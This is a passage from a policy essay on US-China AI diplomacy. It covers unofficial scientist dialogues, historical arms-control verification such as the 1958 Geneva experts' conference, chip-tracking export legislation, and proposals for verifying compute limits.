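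With seven people in a group, one person can change a result. If one official had scored a topic 4 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Topics near the cutoff could easily have landed on the other side. The difference between the groups seems more reliable because it appears across nearly all twelve topics, but the same people scored every topic, so two or three pessimistic officials would have lowered their group's averages throughout.

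Kimmel chose the respondents from professional contacts, with some referrals for the Track II and AI safety group. The officials had been through failed talks, and people who expect talks to fail seldom volunteer for unofficial dialogues. So the poll can't show what share of former officials are pessimistic, or which group is right.

The poll is still useful as a set of informed opinions, especially because Kimmel explains the pessimism. For example, supporters of Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China declare their compute and pause AI training by 2029, compare it to nuclear arms control. Kimmel replies that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind, and might see such an offer as a covert attempt to contain it. A machine-learning researcher could design every part of Plan A correctly and still not anticipate that reaction.

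The agreement Bessent announced in November, on human involvement in major military operations, is closely related to the nuclear topic that the officials favoured. This is consistent with their judgement, but it is only one case.

### The arms control committees of the academies

Scientists from rival countries have worked alongside weapons experts before. The US National Academy of Sciences set up a permanent Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) in 1980. According to the Academy's *Committee on International Security and Arms Control*, CISAC's rotating membership includes scientists, policy experts and military experts, and CISAC advises the government and informs the public.

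CISAC began after the American side broke off scientific meetings with the Soviet Union early in 1980. The academy suggested talks on security and disarmament partly to restart those meetings. A Soviet Communist Party document from December 1980, in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016), describes a committee of 16 led by Marvin Goldberger, president of the California Institute of Technology.

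The two academies' groups started meeting in June 1981. The Americans included Richard Garwin of IBM, who had designed the first hydrogen bomb. By early 1983 he and others had discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons with Evgeny Velikhov, who later helped bring American seismometers to Kazakhstan.

In April 1986 the groups met in Washington for three days, with an agenda that combined items from both sides, according to a summary by the National Academy of Sciences (1986). Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Soviet Union's Institute of Space Research, led one delegation, and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky led the other. Panofsky had taken part in official technical talks in 1959 on detecting nuclear tests, so he had experience in both physics and negotiation.

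Panofsky then tried the same approach with China, which had not yet joined any international nuclear arms control agreement. Zuoyue Wang's *Controlled Exchanges* (2019) describes how the heads of the two countries' academies arranged for Panofsky to meet a group of Chinese scientists on 23 May 1988. The American academy's president, Frank Press, had been President Carter's science adviser.

These contacts lasted, and CISAC's partners came to include advisers to heads of state, senior parliamentarians and military officers, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Archives* (2006). The National Academies describe two sets of talks with China, one with its nuclear weapons establishment and the other with military institutes that work on cyber security.

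Other unofficial US–China talks involved similar people. The participant list in Pacific Forum CSIS's *The Seventh China-US Dialogue on Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2013) begins with Hu Side, a former president of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. It also includes serving colonels from the military's research academy and the defence ministry.

IDAIS includes plenty of the nearest AI equivalents of weapons designers, namely the researchers who invented the methods and the people who build models at companies. It has far fewer people who, like Panofsky, have experience of both the technology and official negotiation. It also has less continuity than a standing committee, which can return to an unresolved point a year later with many of the same people. About half of the 58 IDAIS signers signed only one of the four statements.

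The comparison is also a little unfair to IDAIS, because CISAC began 35 years after Hiroshima, when arms control was already a profession with treaties, inspectors and retired negotiators. There are no retired inspectors of AI data centres for IDAIS to invite yet. Having well-connected members doesn't prove that the academies' talks changed policy.

### Can specialists join later?

It was reasonable to start with AI scientists. In 2023 many officials doubted that advanced AI posed an extreme risk, and inspections can't be planned until people agree on what inspectors should look for. Famous researchers could make the danger credible in both China and the United States. IAPS, the think tank that later worked on incident channels, knew of fewer warnings about catastrophic risk from leaders of Chinese AI companies than from leaders of American ones. The examples it found included the company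 signatures on the Beijing statement.

Governments were also short of technical knowledge, a problem Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows how to test advanced models but can't stop a company from releasing one. The security agencies have more power but less experience of testing models. China has a similar split. Asia Society says generalists staffed both sides of the 2024 talks in Geneva, although the Carnegie Endowment says the Americans brought technical experts. Either way, an unofficial meeting of scientists offered expertise that the official talks lacked.

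If the plan was to add specialists later, recent papers on verification show that this has happened to some extent. The 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues has 27 authors, including Yanliang Pan of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which studies arms and disarmament. Two others, Robert Trager and Isabella Duan, had signed IDAIS statements. But none of the 27 lists a Chinese institution. Nor does anyone on the RAND paper by Baker and colleagues, whose five authors came from RAND, the University of Bristol and an institute for AI verification.

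Security researchers have also taken part. The *AViD Workshop 2026* took place alongside IEEE S&P, a leading academic conference on computer security, which made it easy for them to attend.

Arms control experts have started meetings of their own. In April 2026, just over a week before the IDAIS meeting in London, more than 100 people from research, government, civil society and the AI industry met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog et al., 2026), written after the meeting, sets out principles for these uses. Pan is one of its five authors, so at least one person links this work to the Oxford report. The organisers adopted the principles themselves, based on the discussions, so they didn't need everyone's signature, but the participants also didn't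 commit themselves to the text.

The November 2026 paper by Shih and colleagues is the best test, because its authors came from both sides and the organisers of IDAIS published it. Two of its twelve authors, Saad Siddiqui and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had signed IDAIS statements. Christoph Winter and José Jaime Villalobos are lawyers, and several others study international relations, which fills part of the gap in drafting expertise. But none of the paper's best-known authors designs chips or has worked as an inspector.

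So specialists have joined the field, as the defence predicts, but mostly in Western research projects. Those projects can produce a sound design, but they can't attach the names of experts from both sides to it, as Pugwash did for the sealed seismic stations.

### The price of bringing in insiders

People with the most useful knowledge are often less free than others to share it. An engineer at Nvidia or Huawei could lose her job, and might break the law, if she explained to foreigners how to defeat a chip's security features.

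Government weapons experts face tighter limits. Asia Society reports that since April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. The people who ran those tests probably know more than any IDAIS signer about how much the models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. They could tell Chinese scientists almost nothing about it, and their presence might make the other participants more careful.

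According to the National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the American and Soviet governments remained important participants in the academies' scientific exchanges, though many American academics had hoped these would be largely free of government interference. Government money helped support the exchanges, the state owned the Soviet and later Russian institutes, and each government could monitor visitors or refuse them visas. The Communist Party was already tracking CISAC's proposal before CISAC and its Soviet counterpart first met.

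Including insiders also makes publication harder. CISAC's summary of the 1986 meeting was marked "privileged". IDAIS publishes its statements under its members' names, and much of its value comes from that publicity. A meeting with weapons designers or company security staff might produce better ideas that nobody outside the meeting could read.

Retired experts can fill some of the gaps. Hu Side had left his post by the time of the 2013 dialogue, so he could draw on decades of experience without speaking for his old institute. Retired experts are less useful on chips and AI models, which change so quickly that an engineer who left a company five years ago may not know how its current products work.

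Separate meetings might also help. The Carnegie Endowment suggests using Track II dialogues for less sensitive exchanges about AI dangers, while the governments' own dialogue could cover more. Company engineers could then explain unpublished flaws in their chips to their own government's negotiators, and the unofficial group could work with chips and attacks that researchers have already described publicly.

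Adding experts with some of the missing skills would reduce candour more than adding others. Treaty drafting relies mostly on published law and precedent, and many inspection procedures are in the texts of old treaties. A retired inspector or a treaty lawyer could therefore join the next IDAIS meeting without making it much less open, and could start by helping to define "sufficient access".

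## Proposing mechanisms before they are ready

Sceptics call the dialogues' verification proposals premature because many of the instruments that inspectors would want to use are still years away. A retired inspector could still start defining "sufficient access" at the next meeting. Proposing an untested device matters less at a meeting than in a law or treaty, because a scientist loses little if the device turns out not to work, while a government may have to rely on it for decades.

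### Why propose something that doesn't work yet

Research takes years, and political opportunities seldom last that long. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how ideas reach the US government's agenda. He found that three things develop largely separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out possible policies, and the public mood or the people in power change. When all three favour the same action, a "policy window" opens. It usually closes soon, because attention moves on or officials feel they have dealt with the problem. Officials rarely have time to invent a policy before then, so they choose from those that specialists have already prepared.

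The US–China talks fit this account quite well. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written on the eve of Trump's visit to Beijing, Singer (2026) argued that there would never be a good time for AI diplomacy between the two countries, but that 2026 was much better than 2024. AI models had begun to find security holes that experts had missed for decades, and China was investing more in AI safety. The governments agreed on a dialogue in May and an incident channel in September. If researchers had waited until May to start developing checks on data centres, and had needed the five years that Harack and colleagues thought possible, they would have finished in 2031. An incident channel needed no new technology, which may be one reason the governments chose it.

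An early proposal also gives engineers and funders a goal, provided it is more specific than the Venice request for verification funds. With a goal such as "detect an unregistered run of 10²⁵ operations in a centre with 25,000 chips", a team would know what to build and the funder would know whether the team had succeeded.

Waiting can also make the task harder. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that AI may speed up AI research, chips may spread to more owners, and more companies may learn to make them, any of which would make AI development harder to monitor. The four researchers, all at MIRI, therefore wrote a complete draft treaty, although they don't expect governments to sign it soon.

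### How an early proposal can do harm

The standard argument against moving too early comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and laws depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

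The dilemma also applies to verification mechanisms, which are technologies too, although writers on AI usually apply it to AI itself. Negotiators who choose a chip feature for verification in its first year don't know how people will learn to cheat it. If they wait to find out, there may be millions of chips without the feature by then.

A weak mechanism can be hard to replace once it is in law. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations did not cover some leading models in its first year in force, and only a new law can change the threshold.

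In a treaty, a weak mechanism could also give false assurance. Suppose two governments rely on a device that catches careless violations but can be fooled by a skilled engineer. The honest government sees a year of clean readings and slows its own research, while the other secretly trains AI models. The honest government might have been safer with no device, because it would have stayed suspicious and kept gathering intelligence.

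A mechanism that fails in public can also make people distrust later, better versions. Something like this happened with the first plan for verifying a nuclear test ban.

### The 1958 Conference of Experts

On 1 July 1958 scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out whether a ban on nuclear tests could be checked. The meeting was official, since their governments had sent them, but they were supposed to discuss only technical questions. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories led the Western experts. Yevgeny Fedorov, who later had the misleading conversation with Wiesner about the number of inspections, led the Eastern ones.

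After seven weeks the experts agreed on a network of about 170 control posts on land and ten ships. Each post would have a staff of about 30 and instruments to detect tremors, sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. They concluded that the network would have a good chance of identifying explosions as small as 5 kilotons. They expected that 20 to 100 tremors a year of at least that size would remain unexplained, and that inspectors could visit the sites.

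The report had an immediate political effect. On 22 August, the day after the conference closed, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban and to suspend American tests for a year once talks began. The talks opened on 31 October. American, British and Soviet testing stopped within days and did not resume until September 1961.

But the 5-kiloton figure had a weak basis. The experts had seismic records from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in 1957. In October 1958, just before the pause, the United States set off several more, which produced weaker tremors than the experts had expected for their size.

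A small error of this kind matters a great deal, because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. The number of earthquakes rises roughly tenfold for each step down in magnitude. If an explosion's magnitude is lower than expected by *d*, the number of earthquakes at least as strong rises by a factor of

10ᵈ

so an error of only 0.3 doubles the number of natural tremors that could be mistaken for a bomb. By the new American estimates, the network would work as well at about 20 kilotons as the experts had thought it would at 5. American negotiators presented the data in Geneva on 5 January 1959, less than five months after the experts had finished.

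A second setback came early in 1959, when Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that exploding a bomb in the middle of a large enough underground cavity might make its signal up to 300 times weaker than normal. On that estimate, a 300-kiloton explosion could look like a 1-kiloton one, although digging a cavity for such a bomb would be an enormous job. An American test in 1966 confirmed the principle, with a 0.38-kiloton explosion in a salt cavity in Mississippi producing a signal about 70 times weaker than normal.

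Soviet negotiators at first refused to discuss the new data. They had accepted a joint scientific report as the basis for a treaty, and now the Americans wanted to reopen it. The physicist Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, had to explain the cavity theory to Soviet scientists late in 1959. He wrote the next year that he had felt deeply embarrassed, because the theory implied that the Soviet Union would cheat on a massive scale. He added that the Russians could fairly have walked out. The meeting ended without agreed conclusions, and Eisenhower then accused the Soviet experts of letting politics guide them.

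Each side had some reason to be suspicious. Opponents of a ban in the United States had encouraged the search for ways to cheat, but the seismic data were real, and ignoring them would have given false assurance. Politicians had treated a provisional estimate as settled, and the experts had no agreed procedure for revising it. If the report had said that the 5-kiloton figure depended on one explosion and that both sides would recalculate it after the next few, the January data might have looked like a routine update instead of a retreat.

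Still, without the conference's report Eisenhower might not have offered talks, and the pause in testing that followed lasted nearly three years. An unofficial meeting could have proposed the same network with less at stake, because either government could have dropped the figure without seeming to go back on its word.

### Location tracking for exported chips

AI chips have prompted a similar argument about whether a mechanism is ready. The United States restricts the sale of its most powerful chips to China, and smugglers try to get around the restrictions. Reuters reported that in 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who once designed chips, planned a bill that would have regulators require chips to be tracked and would stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence.

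Eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), it would require chipmakers to build location verification technology into chips before exporting them. The bill did not include Foster's second idea. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the draft avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also leaves more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down remotely, for later study.

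The Chinese government responded to chip tracking and remote shutdown together. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking, which Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) said appeared to refer to the Chip Security Act. The regulator also cited American experts as saying that Nvidia's "remote shutdown" technology was already mature, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia told the Associated Press its chips had no back doors that would let anyone control them remotely.

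In the United States, the dispute was about whether chip tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). His account is weak evidence on its own, because he sponsors the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. It objects to the industry's demand that someone first validate the technology "at a global deployment scale", since nobody can do that without deploying it.

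Congress then got its policy window in November 2026, when a scandal broke over Nvidia's links to a Chinese businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying, which Beijing denies. Within days, lawmakers of both parties were calling for tougher limits, according to the Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The Chip Security Act had by then been available for 18 months. On 3 December Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The same day Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

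Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. One of the other bills would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act was likely to become law, but had not by 4 December.

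The Act may require less than one would expect from the argument over feasibility. Newsroom America describes a draft that accepts facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips. If the final law allows the same choice, a company could comply without any new technology. But a company's statement is unverified, and officials who treated it as equal to a signal from the chip would be falsely reassured.

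### Did export enforcement spoil a cooperative tool?

A location check could also help the United States and China verify an agreement, for example by confirming that a declared data centre still has its chips. But the Act covers exported chips and would inform the US government, so China would learn nothing about chips in the United States. In a cooperative version, inspectors from both countries would be able to check the location of chips in both.

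The two uses also need different levels of precision. If a server sends a message and gets a reply after *t* milliseconds, the chip can't be farther away than

300 km × *t* ÷ 2

because light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply that reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. That is enough to catch some smuggling. It doesn't show which building the chip is in or what it is computing, and inspectors would need to know both. So even a perfect tracking law would supply only a small part of what an agreement needs.

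Export enforcement has probably made Beijing less likely to accept that part. Chinese officials first encountered chip tracking as a way to deny their companies American technology, and they associated it with remote shutdown even though the bill avoided kill switches. Foster's original plan may have contributed to that association, though the regulator did not name him. The Venice scientists had suggested safety mechanisms on chips in September 2024, eight months before the bill, but they did not say who would receive the data. If they had described a check that applied equally to both countries, Chinese officials would at least have had an alternative to compare with the American version.

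The damage may be limited, however. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it might have found fault with the H20 anyway. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that when the Chinese embassy attacked the three bills in July 2026, it complained that the United States was "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". That is an objection to losing the chips, and it would also apply to a sales ban with no tracking. Chinese scholars also later signed the joint verification paper of November 2026.

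Enforcement may improve the technology. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. Running the software on many machines should show how often such software fails or raises false alarms, which no academic project could afford to find out. A cooperative version may therefore become cheaper to build but harder for China to accept.

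### How much to ask for

MIRI's draft agreement is far more ambitious than anything the dialogues have published. It aims to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition and make up its first executive council. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require the coalition to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

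These limits are very low. At the rough prices used earlier for H100 chips, a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $1.4 million and one of 10²² about $14,000. A single H100 could finish the smaller run in under ten months, so the coalition would need to find almost every chip. Under the draft, it would move existing chips to monitored sites and track new ones from the factory. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and better methods make a given amount of compute more powerful each year. The draft would also ban some research, including work that would make the agreement harder to verify.

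Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. Because most monitoring methods are still years away, governments would at first have to rely on blunter measures, such as closing or consolidating data centres.

The draft is specific enough for an official to say what would break it, unlike any of the IDAIS statements on compute. Its weakness is political. Scher and colleagues concede that the will to adopt it doesn't exist, that it would give up the American lead in AI, and that verification could leak secrets. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify these drawbacks. A reader who thinks the risk is much smaller has little reason to accept them.

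Chinese officials might see the same text as a trap. The draft lets people keep using today's models, and American companies own most of the best ones, so a ban on large new training runs could preserve an American advantage, even though American critics would say it gave up that advantage. Kimmel's warning that Beijing might take a joint pause as covert containment applies especially to a proposal written entirely by Americans.

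Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, want the official talks to attempt much less. They reject arms control as a model, along with binding treaties and even shared norms. Technical experts from each government would tell each other how they test models and reduce risks. Neither country would make its own measures conditional on the other's. They call this approach "parallel," a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Red lines might come later, once the experts had built some trust.

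This approach avoids the problem of readiness, because a country that acts for its own reasons doesn't need to verify what the other is doing. It also addresses some Chinese fears. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks and would not press China to restrict its open models, since Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its companies. Singer likewise rejects any deal that trades chips for safety promises.

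But parallel action works only for measures that each country would want anyway. Washington has its own reasons to keep terrorists from using American models, whatever Beijing does. It has much less reason to slow its leading companies if Chinese companies will catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Governments that want to slow a race therefore need to promise restraint on the condition that their rivals do the same, and they need a way to verify that their rivals comply. If officials wait for trust before anyone works on verification tools, they may gain that trust and still be unable to act on it.

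### Joint research without a promise

Scientists can work on the instruments together without any commitment from their governments. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which each side pursues a shared aim separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The Brookings proposal is coordination. If Chinese and American engineers built and tested a monitoring device in the same laboratory, that would be collaboration, and both countries would understand the device.

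American and Chinese researchers already have some joint work to build on. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American papers in the field have no foreign authors.

The risks of joint research depend on the subject. Safety research can make models more capable, as happened when developers began training models on people's ratings of their answers, and the gain might help one country more than the other. Joint tests of whether a model can help build a biological or nuclear weapon could reveal military secrets, and a partner could hide a back door in shared equipment. Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of research and find that two, verification mechanisms and shared protocols, may be particularly suitable for rivals to work on together. Verification mechanisms are a good place to start because a device that records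 network traffic, for example, doesn't make a model more capable.

One of their historical examples shows how rivals can share a technology safely. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and each country was safer if the other's weapons had them.

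The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. To address the fear of hidden equipment, it allowed the host country to inspect the aircraft before the flight and check that it carried only agreed sensors, which were limited in how much detail they could record. The host could also insist on supplying the aircraft itself. A data centre's owner could have the same rights over a monitoring device.

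Joint verification research teaches each side how to cheat. This is less of a drawback than it sounds, because a check that works only while the other government doesn't know its flaws isn't good enough for a treaty. Cryptographers similarly assume that an enemy will eventually learn their methods, so they publish them and keep only the keys secret.

The broadest agreement on what to research is the Singapore Consensus, which came out of a meeting in April 2025. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute published in July 2026. All four founders of IDAIS sat on its steering committee. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, all in a personal capacity. The second edition gave new weight to helping society withstand failures and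 misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

The document describes itself as "not a policy document", which helps to explain how so many competitors could support it. It says that each side gives up little or nothing by agreeing on priorities and sharing much of the resulting knowledge, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. That is harder to accept for one of the priorities, "uplift studies", which measure how much a model improves a would-be attacker's ability to make a biological weapon. The method of such a study may be safe to share, but an attacker could learn from detailed results which model to use and where it helps most. Singer similarly wants the two governments to compare how they organise tests, but not to share specialised biological knowledge or the prompts that get models to reveal sensitive data.

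The Consensus acknowledges that research without commitment has another limit, since existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents but developers had not used them. The science of protecting against AI-generated images of child abuse is comparatively mature, and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. Joint research is valuable where nobody yet knows how to do something, such as checking a rival's data centre, but it can become an excuse for delay where a method already exists.

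### When to float an idea, fund it or commit to it

Floating an idea requires the least evidence. The idea need only be possible in principle, but those who float it should say what remains unproven and what result would make them abandon it. For a monitoring device, they should also say who would receive the data, since the chip-tracking dispute shows how quickly people assume the worst. Unofficial groups are the right ones to float ideas, and they should do so early, before a government proposes a one-sided version for its own purposes. They should be more cautious about exact numbers, which can look like offers, as Khrushchev and Kennedy found.

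An idea deserves substantial funding once someone can describe a test it might fail. To test a location check, for example, engineers could place chips at secret sites, have a hostile team try to fake the replies, and count the errors. A funder can commit before knowing whether governments will want the result, because waiting to find out could mean missing the policy window. But it needs to know what the partners will learn from each other and whether either could use that knowledge to do harm. The experiments should start on rented chips and public models, where there is little to steal.

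Governments should demand much more before they commit to a mechanism. People with the skill and motive to cheat should have tried to defeat it, and governments should know roughly how often they succeeded. The agreement should also set the limit separately from the method of checking it, so that the parties can replace a failing device without renegotiating the limit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty eventually worked this way. Its 150-kiloton limit stayed the same from 1974, while the 1990 protocol changed how the two countries checked it. A fixed date for reviewing the evidence would also help, because either side could then raise new data without accusing the other of bad faith.

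Two governments can commit to a promise before anyone can verify it if each would keep it for its own sake or would lose little if the other broke it. A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control arguably meets the first condition, and an incident channel meets the second. A limit on training compute meets neither, since a government that kept to it while its rival cheated could fall badly behind. Scientists can reasonably propose such a limit now and test ways to check it, but governments should not rely on those checks for their security until the tests have gone well.
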